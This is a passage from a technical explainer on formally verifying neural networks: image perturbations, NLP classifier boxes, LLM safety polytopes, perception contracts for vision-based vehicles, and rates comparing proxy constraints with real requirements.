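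A longer range of movement makes the description looser. As a stroke one pixel wide passes over a pixel, the pixel's brightness rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Over the whole passage, the best straight lines above and below that curve are constant at 1 and 0, which is no better than a box. If the translator splits the range at the point where the stroke is centred on the pixel, each half is exactly linear again.

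Rotations are harder because points move along arcs, and blending multiplies a horizontal position by a vertical one. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues fitted lines to each pixel's brightness at sampled angles, computed a limit on how far the true brightness could cross those lines at any angle in the range, and moved the lines outwards by that amount. The resulting over-approximation gets tighter as the range of angles gets shorter. Splitting a 60-degree range into 0.1-degree steps takes 600 queries. If two shifts and an angle vary together, splitting each into 100 pieces takes a million.

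The proof covers only the movements that someone has listed. A proof about rotation does not cover the differences between two people's handwritten 3s, or between two pedestrians, because they are not rotated copies of each other. The proof also applies only to computed shifts of a stored image, which leave out the new parts of the scene that a real camera records at the edge of the picture when it moves.

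### Describing the input by the network's own neurons

Geng and colleagues propose replacing the pixel box with an *activation pattern*, a list of ReLU neurons that must be on and others that must be off. To build the pattern for a digit, they run the network on all training images of that digit and list a neuron as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of them, or "off" if it is off for at least that share. They leave out neurons that vary more. Each entry is a linear constraint on one neuron's incoming sum, so existing solvers can use the pattern directly.

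The choice of δ sets the size of the region. A lower δ adds more neurons to the list, and fewer images then satisfy all the conditions. Adding up the published counts for the ten digits gives the following totals for the 10,000 test images:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
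| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 1, the region is too large to be useful for proofs, because for any two digits Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no such input exists.

The paper's main result concerns the digit 1. In a pixel box with ε = 0.2 around a training image of a 1, the solver found images that the network classifies as a 0, a 2 or an 8, and it ran out of time on the other six digits. With the pattern at δ = 0.99 and no pixel limit, the solver proved that the network labels every image following the pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The paper's abstract gives 84% as the share for MNIST, but the share across all ten digits at this δ is 78%.

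This covers far more unseen images than any pixel box, but the region no longer has an independent meaning. The pattern comes from the network under test, so the proof shows that one part of the network's behaviour implies another. If the network learned to recognise a 1 by some accidental feature of the training images, the pattern may well include that feature. The evidence that images following the pattern look like a 1 comes from the test set, where no other digit followed the pattern at δ = 0.99. The region may still contain many images that look like nothing recognisable. Retraining the network also changes the pattern, so an engineer cannot use it as a fixed standard for comparing two networks.

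Cheng, Huang and colleagues reintroduce human judgement in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied a network developed by Audi that reads a camera image and proposes the next point for the car to drive to. One requirement was that the network should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The limit on steering is linear in the network's output, but nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as limits on millions of pixels.

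Their method learns the condition on the image from examples. People label images as showing a right-hand bend or not, and a small second network is trained to predict those labels from the neuron values in one of the main network's last layers. The solver then checks whether any values in that layer would make the second network output "right-hand bend" while the main network outputs a steer far to the left. It can ignore the earlier layers because every image produces some set of values in the chosen layer.

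Most combinations of values in that layer never occur in practice, and allowing all of them would cause false alarms. Cheng and colleagues therefore record each neuron's range over the training images, which came from one stretch of a German motorway, and search only within those ranges. Separate ranges were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car must check that the values stay within these limits, because the proof does not apply outside them.

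Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead, and suspect that the problem lies in the network itself. The second network was barely better than chance at detecting another property, whether there is traffic in the neighbouring lanes. The last layers of the main network appear to discard information that it does not need for its output, and no classifier attached there can recover it.

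The learned condition can also be wrong about an image. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability that an image shows the property but the second network misses it, and say that the guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ. When the property is rare, this probability can be high even if the network misses many of the images that show it. If 5% of images show a strong right-hand bend and the second network misses a fifth of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee holds with 99% probability, although the proof leaves out one in five of the images with such a bend.

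### Boxes around sentences

To handle text, a language system first converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding model is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. A translator can draw a box around a sentence's embedding and use a solver to check whether a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the example of a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when asked. People can phrase the question in countless ways, and the chatbot has to recognise all of them. A box around one phrasing covers infinitely many points, but most of them correspond to no sentence. There is also no way to turn a point back into text, so an engineer cannot read a solver's counterexample to decide whether it is spurious, as they could if it were an image or an aircraft's position.

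The researchers used 3,400 questions about whether the speaker is a robot and 989 medical queries. For each type of box, they measured the share of boxes in which a solver could prove that the classifier always gives the same answer, and the share of rephrased sentences that fell inside a box. They generated the rephrasings automatically, mainly by changing letters and words.

| Region around each sentence | Robot: proved | Robot: rephrasings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rephrasings inside |
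|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of ±0.005 | 89% | 1.95% | 98% | 0.09% |
| Box of ±0.05 | 2% | 38% | 38% | 28% |
| Box around the sentence and its rephrasings | 12% | 48% | 62% | 29% |
| The same, with a classifier trained on such boxes | 45% | 48% | 82% | 29% |

The smallest boxes look best if one reports only the share of proofs, as papers on this subject usually had. For the medical queries, 98% of the boxes passed, but together they contained 10 of 11,209 rephrasings. (The figures in the first row come from a less precise solver than the others, so the true share of boxes that hold may be higher still.)

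Boxes shaped around actual rephrasings worked better than boxes with equal sides drawn around one sentence. The two shares in each row do not describe the same boxes, since the rephrasings may lie in boxes without a proof. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only boxes with a proof, and these contained 22% of the robot rephrasings and 71% of the medical ones. Judging by the published counts, the test sentences appear to include those used to draw the boxes. If so, the shares for new sentences would be lower.

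They also checked how often a box contained a sentence with a different meaning, using rephrased sentences from outside the category. In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes (0.09%) contained such sentences, and 101 of the 40,270 rephrased sentences lay inside them. One was "You a chump", a rephrasing of "Are you a chump?". None of the medical boxes contained any.

The figure of 0.09% leaves out another source of error. The boxes enclose rephrasings that are supposed to keep the original meaning, and some of these came from Vicuna, a language model. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of sentences from the robot dataset. One judged that 20% no longer fit the original label, and the other judged that 24% did not. If the original was a question about being a robot, such a rephrasing lies inside the box because the box was drawn around it, and the search for sentences with the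 wrong meaning did not count it. If a fifth of the rephrasings are wrong and the errors are independent, more than half of the boxes drawn around four or five rephrasings contain at least one with the wrong meaning.

That estimate is rough because the sample is small, the errors probably cluster around certain sentences, and the two people often disagreed about which rephrasings were wrong. The researchers also filtered out rephrasings whose embeddings were far from the original's, but they had no direct evidence that this removed the right ones. For the medical queries, the two people judged only 4% and 0% of the labels to be wrong, although one of them was unsure about 26%.

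How much such an error matters depends on the purpose of the box. If the box stands for "the user is asking whether this is a machine", an unrelated sentence inside it leads to an unnecessary disclosure. If it stands for "this request is harmless", a dangerous request inside it goes undetected. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend verifying boxes only for the category that the system must catch, although questions outside every box still have no guarantee.

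The proof also covers only the classifier, which has 128 neurons in its hidden layer and receives 30 numbers per sentence. It does not cover the much larger embedding model. Casadio and colleagues suggest placing such a classifier in front of a language model as a filter, because the language model is far too large for current verifiers.

### Safety polytopes in language models

Other researchers draw the boundary using the language model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes a method that learns a polytope in a space computed from the hidden state, so that safe text lies inside and unsafe text outside. The linear constraints that bound the polytope are used to detect unsafe text while the model is running, and no solver uses them to prove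 anything.

The constraints are learned from texts labelled safe or unsafe. Each safe text should satisfy all the constraints with some margin, and each unsafe text should violate at least one. Each constraint defines one face of the safe region, so different faces can detect different kinds of harm. One face came to respond to kidnapping and another to bullying, although the training labels did not include these categories. A layer of ReLU neurons transforms the hidden state before the constraints are applied, so the faces are flat in the transformed numbers but not in the hidden state itself.

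When the hidden state leaves the polytope, the method moves it back inside with the smallest possible change before the model produces its next word. Chen and colleagues tested this on nine kinds of attack meant to make a model produce harmful text. The table also shows how accurately the polytope and an ordinary neural network of the same size separated safe from unsafe examples.

| Model | Accuracy: polytope | Accuracy: ordinary network | Attacks that succeed: no defence | Attacks that succeed: polytope |
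|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 27.57% | 11.81% |

The polytope misclassifies between 9% and 16% of the examples. Its accuracy is 2 to 6 percentage points below the ordinary network's, which is a rough measure of the accuracy lost by restricting to a polytope. But a deeper ordinary network did no better than the polytope on two of the three models, so part of the difference may come from how well each one trained. The polytope worked better than either network as a basis for correcting the hidden state.

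Accuracy combines false alarms with missed hazards, but one experiment suggests how common the false alarms were. When Chen and colleagues had Ministral-8B refuse every request that the polytope flagged, its score on ordinary exam questions fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. If refusals count as wrong answers, the polytope must have flagged roughly half of these harmless questions. Correcting the hidden state instead left the score almost unchanged, at 63.3%, but under many of the attacks it made the same model produce incoherent text. The correction is also approximate, with no formal guarantee that the new state lies inside the polytope or that the resulting text is safe.

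In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) train a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm. They first train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents the hidden state with a few active features at a time. With these features, two flat faces worked best for 12 of the 14 categories on the newer model Qwen3.5-9B, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed 20 to 30 faces for all the categories together. Accuracy per category ranged from about 95% to 99%.

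They also tested whether flat faces are the right shape by replacing each one with a cone whose width is adjusted during training. The cones tended to fit better where unsafe texts were concentrated in one direction. But the best cone settings averaged 96.7% accuracy, while the published figures for flat faces on the same model average 97.0%. Using a flat boundary therefore seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all, on this test.

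The choice of language model made a larger difference. Uehara and colleagues reached 95% accuracy for misinformation on Qwen3.5-9B, but only 69% to 73% on the older and smaller Qwen2-1.5B, whichever of three ways they used to set up the faces. The hidden state of a weaker model, like the Audi network's last layers, may not contain the distinction that the constraint needs. All of these accuracies are for texts from the same collection as the training data, and the researchers left testing against attacks designed to get around the constraints for later work.

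## Cameras in a control loop: bounding what the network reports

When a network steers a vehicle by camera, the requirement is easy to write for the vehicle, as it was for emergency braking. A car should stay in its lane, and an aircraft should stay on the runway. Engineers usually know the equations of motion and the steering formula too, but they lack a formula for the images that a camera can produce from a given position. From the same point on a runway, the camera's image differs at noon, at dusk and in rain.

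A proof about the vehicle therefore needs a substitute for the missing formula. One option replaces both the camera and the network with a bound on the error in the reported position. Another replaces only the camera, using a program that draws images. Some studies leave out the vehicle and check how the network responds to small changes in its input.

### How much error the controller can tolerate

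In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues studied a small electric car that keeps its lane in a simulator. A network finds the lane markings in each image, and further software uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. The steering formula uses only these two estimates. The method replaces everything from the camera to the estimates with a set of possible estimates for each true position. If the car is safe whichever estimates in the set the controller receives, it is also safe with the real network, provided that the real estimates always lie in the set.

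The size of the set comes from the controller. Suppose the car is parallel to the lane and d metres to one side of its centre, and the software reports the right heading but a distance of r. With the study's settings, the steering moves the front axle back by about 0.045·r metres before the next image, a tenth of a second later:

new distance = d − 0.045·r

The car must not move farther from the centre. When its actual offset d is positive, this holds if the reported offset r is between 0 and about 44·d. The network can therefore overestimate the offset by a factor of up to about 44, but it must not place the car on the wrong side of the lane.

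Now suppose the software reports 0.9·d − 0.2 on average. At d = 1 the average report is 0.7, so individual reports can fall up to 0.7 below it before they reach 0. If one set of limits has to cover all positions from 0.9 to 1.2 metres, the margin is the smallest in that range, 0.61. At d = 0.2 the average report is −0.02, which is already on the wrong side of 0, so no safe set exists around it.

Hsieh and colleagues do this for distance and heading together. They divide the car's possible positions into cells, fit a linear function to the reports in each cell, and use an optimiser to find a safe margin around it. This produces a piecewise linear model of perception that is safe by construction. A program checker also confirmed the result for the controller's C code.

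Proving that the real reports lie in these sets is well beyond current techniques, so the researchers measured how often they do, using at least 300 simulated images per cell. With 160 cells, more than 90% of reports fell inside the sets in several cells, but the share was close to zero around the lane centre. The images mixed day and dawn lighting, so there are no separate figures for each. Testing only on two-lane roads, instead of three road types, raised the shares.

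The low shares at the centre come from the condition rather than the network. A car exactly in the centre can't get any closer to it, so any error counts as a violation. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the car stay within a fixed region, the low shares disappeared.

They conclude that the car is safe in the best cells, because the sets there probably contain all the reports. A measured share of 90% doesn't support this, since one report in ten lies outside the sets. With 300 images, it shows with 90% confidence only that the true share is at least 84%. "Safe" also means only that the middle of the front axle stays in the lane, so almost half the car can be outside.

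### Perception contracts and lighting

Later work calls such a substitute a perception contract. It assigns a set of reports to each true state and must meet two conditions. *Conformance* means that the network's actual report always lies in the set for the current state. *Correctness* means that the vehicle meets its requirement whichever reports from these sets the controller receives. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) constructed contracts automatically for the lane-keeping car and for a farm robot that follows crop rows.

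*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a simulated aircraft landing by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and must stay within a series of shrinking boxes as it descends. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The simulation varies the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

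This method starts from data instead of the controller's requirements. It samples positions and lighting conditions, fits a function to the average report, and chooses a margin wide enough to contain a target share of the reports, here 90%. It then computes every path the aircraft could take if the reports stayed within those margins. If some paths leave the boxes, the method splits the starting region, discards lighting conditions in which the reports are far from the truth, fits a new contract to the remaining conditions, and computes the paths again.

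After 12 rounds, all the computed landing paths stayed within the boxes. The table also includes the study's other system, a drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light.

| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reports inside the contract, sampled states | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Reports inside the contract, during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights that broke the requirement, accepted conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
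| Flights that broke the requirement, discarded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last row suggests that most of the conditions the method discarded really were dangerous. Some would be hard to guess. The landing system performed poorly in very dim and very bright ambient light, but also in nearly normal light when the sun was at a certain angle, because glare hid the key points. With the sun at the same angle and less ambient light, it worked well, because the sun made up for the dimness.

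Discarding conditions also narrows the requirement. The aircraft now has to stay within the boxes only when the light is in the accepted range, so someone has to check the light before relying on the result. Li and colleagues add that the conformance figures apply only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples. The two rows of conformance figures show how much the choice of samples matters, even within one simulator.

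Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, use contracts to search for conditions in which a vision-based system remains stable, and test a landing system on simulated and Google Earth images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract in reverse while the system is running, to find the true states that could have produced a given report.

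### What 95% per frame means for a whole drive

Suppose the lane-keeping car takes ten images per second for one minute, and 95% of its 600 reports conform to the contract. In the worst case, each of the other 30 frames, the bad ones, makes the car steer as far as it can to the same side. With the study's speed and steering limit, the front axle moves 16 cm sideways in the first bad frame and farther in each consecutive one, as the car turns. Starting from the lane centre, the car leaves the lane after nine bad frames in a row.

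The figure of 95% doesn't say whether that will happen. Each row below has 95% conformance per frame over many drives:

| Where the bad frames occur | Drives with no bad frame | Drives with nine or more in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with a 5% chance | about 4 in 100 trillion | about 1 in a billion |
| In every frame of one drive in 20 | 95% | 5% |
| In three seconds of glare on every drive | none | all |

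If bad frames are independent, the proof applies to practically no drive, because it assumes that every report conforms. The car would still almost always stay in its lane, because good frames bring it back, and bad frames separated by only a few good ones would very rarely add up enough to take it out. But about 7% of drives would have three bad frames in a row, which could turn the car beyond the 15 degrees of heading that the proof covers. With three seconds of glare, every drive could end outside the lane. Most bad frames would probably cause less steering than this, so the table shows what could happen at the given percentage, not what is likely.

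Errors in camera-based perception are usually correlated over time. The light changes little during a short drive, and a network gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. If its estimate of the lane is wrong in low sun, it will probably be wrong again a tenth of a second later, when the car has moved 28 centimetres. Hsieh and colleagues treat the environment as constant throughout a drive. Correlation matters greatly when the contract holds only most of the time. If the contract always holds, the proof covers every possible sequence of conforming reports, including those with correlated errors.

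The two were only loosely connected in the landing simulations. Each of the 30 flights produced about 1,000 reports, and 410 reports in total were outside the contract. If such reports had occurred independently, only about one flight in a million would have had none. But only one flight left the computed set of paths, and it still met the requirement. Reports outside the contract therefore did little harm in these flights, though 30 flights without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

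*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the change of conditions as a separate problem. It builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from it, and checks whether the guarantee still holds in the environment where the system will operate.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

If a program can draw the camera image for any position, a solver can check the program and the network as one system. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and software reduces the picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways position p and heading error θ, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

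The researchers trained a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. In a GAN, one network, the generator, learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from the originals. This generator takes the position, the heading and two *latent variables*, extra numbers that account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller's network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

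They then divided position and heading into 16,384 cells and followed the aircraft from cell to cell, as Julian and Kochenderfer had done for collision avoidance. For each cell, the verifier found the full range of steering angles the network could produce for any values of the latent variables. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the 20-metre-wide runway from any starting position on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, where it probably can't turn in time. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

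These results hold only for generated images. To check how well those images represent the training images, Katz and colleagues used a solver to find the closest generated image to each training image, counting a change of one pixel from white to black as a distance of 1. In the worst match, the edge line was at a slightly different angle. An exact match is unlikely for any image, so the generated set doesn't contain the training images, let alone every image the camera could take. The proof can miss hazards because it fails the containment test. Enlarging the set by the measured distances would cover the training images, and the researchers suggest combining generated images with pixel noise in future work.

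The original images also came from a simulator and showed only a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator often drew visibly flawed images at the extremes of the latent variables, so the researchers reduced the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which left 64% of the combinations. The images became more realistic, but what the proof covered then depended partly on the quality of the generator.

Later work has made the proofs much tighter. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) treats two control steps as one large network, which reduces the error that builds up between steps. For the taxiing aircraft, the region around the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240.

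They also checked a car that must brake before it reaches a stopped vehicle. Simulation found unsafe outcomes in 34.6% of the starting cells, and the method proved 26.7% safe. The other 38.7% were inconclusive, mostly because the method rounds to whole cells. A nearly stationary car moves only a small part of a cell per step, but the method has to assume it may have reached the next cell. After enough steps, the method can't rule out that the car has hit the vehicle ahead.

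Slowing the controller from 20 actions a second to 5 reduced the share of inconclusive cells to 3.5%, but simulation found 4.4% more unsafe cells. An engineer who judged the two versions by the share of cells proved safe would choose the one that brakes slightly worse. Cai and colleagues also state that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. Their four latent variables range only from −0.01 to 0.01, which probably allows little variation between images from the same distance.

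### Cameras described by geometry or physical conditions

A geometric camera model calculates the image instead of learning it from training data. In the simplest version, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the middle of the image, where f depends on the lens. If f is 100 and a runway marking is 20 metres ahead and between 4.9 and 5.1 metres to the side, the marking appears between 24.5 and 25.5 pixels from the middle. A range of positions thus gives a range of images.

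*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds a mapping of this general kind from states to images and proves that the resulting bounds on the vehicle's path are sound. Such a proof doesn't cover anything the geometry leaves out, such as tyre marks, shadows or a wet surface. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), geometric models work well for runways and lanes but not in less structured surroundings. It also describes a conflict in the generative approach, where designers choose latent variables to produce diverse images but a verifier needs a narrow set with a physical meaning.

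*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses that conflict with a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, so a box of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions that a person can understand and question. The generator multiplies some image features by functions of the latent variables, and the verifier bounds these products with McCormick envelopes. On held-out images, the generator was more accurate than earlier GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

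They also combined several methods of analysis. With the older GAN, the combination settled every cell of the greyscale braking problem, including the 38% that had been inconclusive. With the new generator, it settled over 80% of the cells in a colour version that nobody had verified before. A cell also counts as settled if the search found a crash in it, even though other starting points in that cell may be safe.

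The proof lets the conditions change at every step, although they stayed constant throughout each drive in the training data. It therefore covers every sequence of conditions in the box, including steady glare. This avoids the problem with per-frame percentages but can cause false alarms, since real light seldom changes completely between two images. Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the generator is faithful. They test this by comparing images, and the comparison images also come from a simulator.

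### Checking the network without the vehicle

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues checked two networks developed by Boeing, each on its own, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*. One is an image classifier with about 100,000 neurons that labels objects ahead of an aircraft as a vehicle, a person or something new. For 20 correctly classified images, the researchers used pixel boxes to test whether small changes could alter the label, with a limit of two hours per query.

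| Largest change per pixel | Label proved constant | Label can change | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring levels in an ordinary digital image are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. The boxes in the first two rows are narrower than that. Each of the 26 proofs would then cover only one image that such a camera could record, the original. At 0.01, a box contains other recordable images, but there were no proofs. One of the counterexamples made the network report a vehicle as a new kind of object.

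The other network decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because another vehicle might be in the way. Its eight inputs are the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and the other vehicle, rather than images. The check again allowed each input to change by a fixed amount. In 50 situations without a collision, the decision never changed, even at the largest amount, 1.5. Of 50 situations that led to a collision, the decision stayed the same in 48 at the smallest amount, 0.05, and in 45 at 1.5.

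Some of these failures may be false alarms. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that a large enough change turns a collision into a situation where landing is safe, so the network is right to change its decision. When they varied one input at a time, the other vehicle's speed had the most effect. This fits their explanation, because a slower vehicle may not reach the runway in time to collide.

Stability under small changes also does not show whether the original output was right. The researchers selected only cases the networks handled correctly, but the image classifier's overall error rate was 30%. A network that always reported the lane centre 50 cm too far to the left would pass any such test, and the car would drive 50 cm off centre.

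## Measuring how often the proxy and the requirement disagree

A person or a program can check many requirements one case at a time, even when a solver cannot prove them. For example, a stability test cannot detect that a car drives off centre, but anyone who measures the car's position on the road can. Enough of these checks show how often the proxy constraint and the requirement disagree, and in which direction.

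A reviewer can proceed as follows:

1. Write the requirement as a test that applies to a single case.
2. List every step of the translation and the direction in which it can err.
3. Check the formula itself before checking the network.
4. Replay the solver's counterexamples against the requirement, to estimate false alarms.
5. Search for violations of the requirement among cases that pass the proxy, to estimate missed hazards.
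6. Repeat the queries with a finer linearization and see whether the verdict changes.

### The requirement and the list of changes

The test should cover the whole system, because people can state the requirement precisely at that level. Seshia and colleagues, for example, write their emergency braking requirement in Signal Temporal Logic. A program only needs to evaluate that formula on a recorded drive, so the formula doesn't have to be in a form a solver accepts.

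For aircraft, let r be the horizontal distance and h the altitude difference, both in feet. The test is a single number for each simulated encounter:

m = the smallest value of max(r − 500, |h| − 100) during the encounter

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs exactly when m is negative. If two aircraft at the same altitude pass 600 feet apart, m is 100. The simulation needs short time steps, or it could miss an NMAC that occurs between two of them.

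The near mid-air collision (NMAC) is also a proxy. Katz and colleagues explain in their review of collision avoidance systems that it lets a simulator treat aircraft as points, without modeling their shapes. They put the probability that an NMAC is an actual collision below 0.1, so a reviewer should say whether a rate refers to NMACs or to collisions.

For the linear check of the vertical collision avoidance networks, the list of changes might look like this:

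| Change | Possible error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC in place of a collision | False alarms | Use the aircraft's real dimensions |
| One advisory in place of an encounter | Both | Simulate the rest of the encounter |
| Straight lines in place of a curve, on the safe side | False alarms | Shorten the lines |
| Slowest closing speed in place of the actual one | False alarms | Replay at realistic speeds |
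| Pilot responds at once | Missed hazards | Replay with a delay |
| No check of states where every advisory looks unsafeable | Missed hazards | Simulate from those states |
| Exact arithmetic in place of floating point | Both | Run the network as deployed |

If even one row has missed hazards, the proof no longer shows that the requirement holds, however cautious the other rows are. Caution in one row may happen to make up for missed hazards in another, but only testing can show this.

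### Checking the formula before the network

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write formally verified software, audits its own specifications, the formulas that state what a program must do. The audit flags a specification if the reference program violates it, no program can satisfy it, or it contradicts another specification. In one project, seven specifications failed because they left out a condition on the inputs they applied to.

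All three checks also apply to neural networks. If a trusted reference, such as the original lookup table, violates the proxy, either the reference or the formula is wrong. A linear program can show whether the input region contains any points. If a mistyped limit makes the region empty, the solver returns "holds" for every network. If two requirements specify different outputs for overlapping input regions, no network can satisfy both, as happens with large pixel boxes.

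Such errors are common even in formulas that experts wrote to serve as the correct answer. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks with human-written specifications. They found faulty specifications for 80 tasks, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. An earlier audit that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18. The faulty specifications tended to be too weak, the kind of error that causes a safety requirement to miss hazards. For another 13 tasks, the description in words could reasonably be read in more than one way.

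A correct program is also weak evidence that its specification is correct. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), language models wrote both a specification and a fix for real software problems. Auditors who had not seen the fixes rejected 92.3% of the specifications where the fix failed, but also 50.5% of those where it worked. These percentages are for ordinary software and may not apply to queries about networks, but someone writing a query can make the same mistakes.

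People can't reliably check a formula by reading it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formulas in Signal Temporal Logic that constrained a robot team's plans in a game of capture the flag, and asked whether every plan the formula allowed would win. Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. When a formula allowed plans that lost, they were wrong more often than right, because they tended to approve whatever they saw. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no measurable difference. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of similar misreadings, points out that a tool will apply the property as written, even if the user wanted something else.

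A reviewer will probably learn more from concrete cases. For each linear constraint in the proxy, a program can produce one case just inside the boundary and one just outside. Someone who knows the system can then say whether the requirement is also met in the first case and violated in the second.

### Replaying counterexamples and refining the lines

The reviewer should first run each counterexample through the network as deployed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a benchmark on floating-point errors in which 3% of the verification tools' verdicts were wrong, and notes that the same query can give different results on different hardware. If the violation persists, the reviewer simulates what follows and computes m.

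Bak and Tran checked whether collisions in their rounded system also occurred in the original one for the ACAS Xu networks. They replayed the point deepest inside each set of unsafe starting states, because points on the edge can cause numerical problems. When a collision did not occur in the original system, they halved the grid spacing for position, speed or heading, rotating among the three, and searched again.

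The estimate also depends on which points are replayed. Solvers often return points on the edge of a region, as Julian and colleagues observed with Reluplex. A straight line and the curve it replaces can disagree only near the edge, so replaying edge points may exaggerate the share of false alarms. If the solver can describe each violating region, random points from inside it give a fairer sample.

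To check whether the linearization affects a verdict, the reviewer can draw the hazardous input region once slightly too large and once slightly too small. If the network passes with the larger region, it satisfies the curved formula, and if it fails with the smaller region, it violates it. If it fails only with the larger region, the verdict depends on the lines, and they need to be shorter. When the verdict never changes, as in the 2019 test on vertical avoidance, the lines are probably not the problem, but the other changes in the list still need testing.

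Refinement can require a lot of computation. Halving all three of Bak and Tran's spacings multiplies the number of cells by 32, from 1.27 million to about 40 million. They point out that a search for counterexamples can refine only the cells that failed, which avoids most of this computation.

### Four rates from the same counts

Suppose a reviewer simulates a million encounters and records for each whether the proxy and the requirement were met:

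| | Requirement met | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy met** | 989,980 | 20 missed hazards |
| **Proxy violated** | 9,920 false alarms | 80 real faults |

These counts give four rates, each with a different denominator:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among all alarms | 9,920 / 10,000 | 99.2% |
| False alarms among acceptable cases | 9,920 / 999,900 | 1.0% |
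| Missed hazards among passed cases | 20 / 990,000 | 0.002% |
| Missed hazards among all hazards | 20 / 100 | 20% |

An engineer who has to investigate alarms needs the top rate. Someone judging a safety claim needs the third, the chance that a case that passed is dangerous. The last rate measures how well the proxy detects hazards. This proxy's miss rate can be accurately reported as 0.002% or 20%, depending on the denominator, so a report should always state which denominator it uses.

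### Queries, volume and encounters

The rates also depend on what counts as a case. Suppose a network gives bad advice whenever the intruder flies faster than 950 ft/s, and the input range is 0 to 1,000 ft/s. An engineer divides the speeds below 900 ft/s into ten wide slices and the rest into ten slices of 10 ft/s each, and runs one query per slice. Five of the 20 queries (25%) fail, although the bad speeds make up 5% of the range. If one real intruder in 10,000 flies that fast, the advice is bad in 0.01% of encounters.

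The share of queries on which the proxy and the requirement disagree depends on how someone divided the range, and the share of volume depends on where the range ends. Only the share of encounters describes how often they will disagree in use, and calculating it requires a model of which encounters occur. According to Katz and colleagues, the models used to develop ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For new types of aircraft there may be too little data, in which case designers have to rely on expert judgement.

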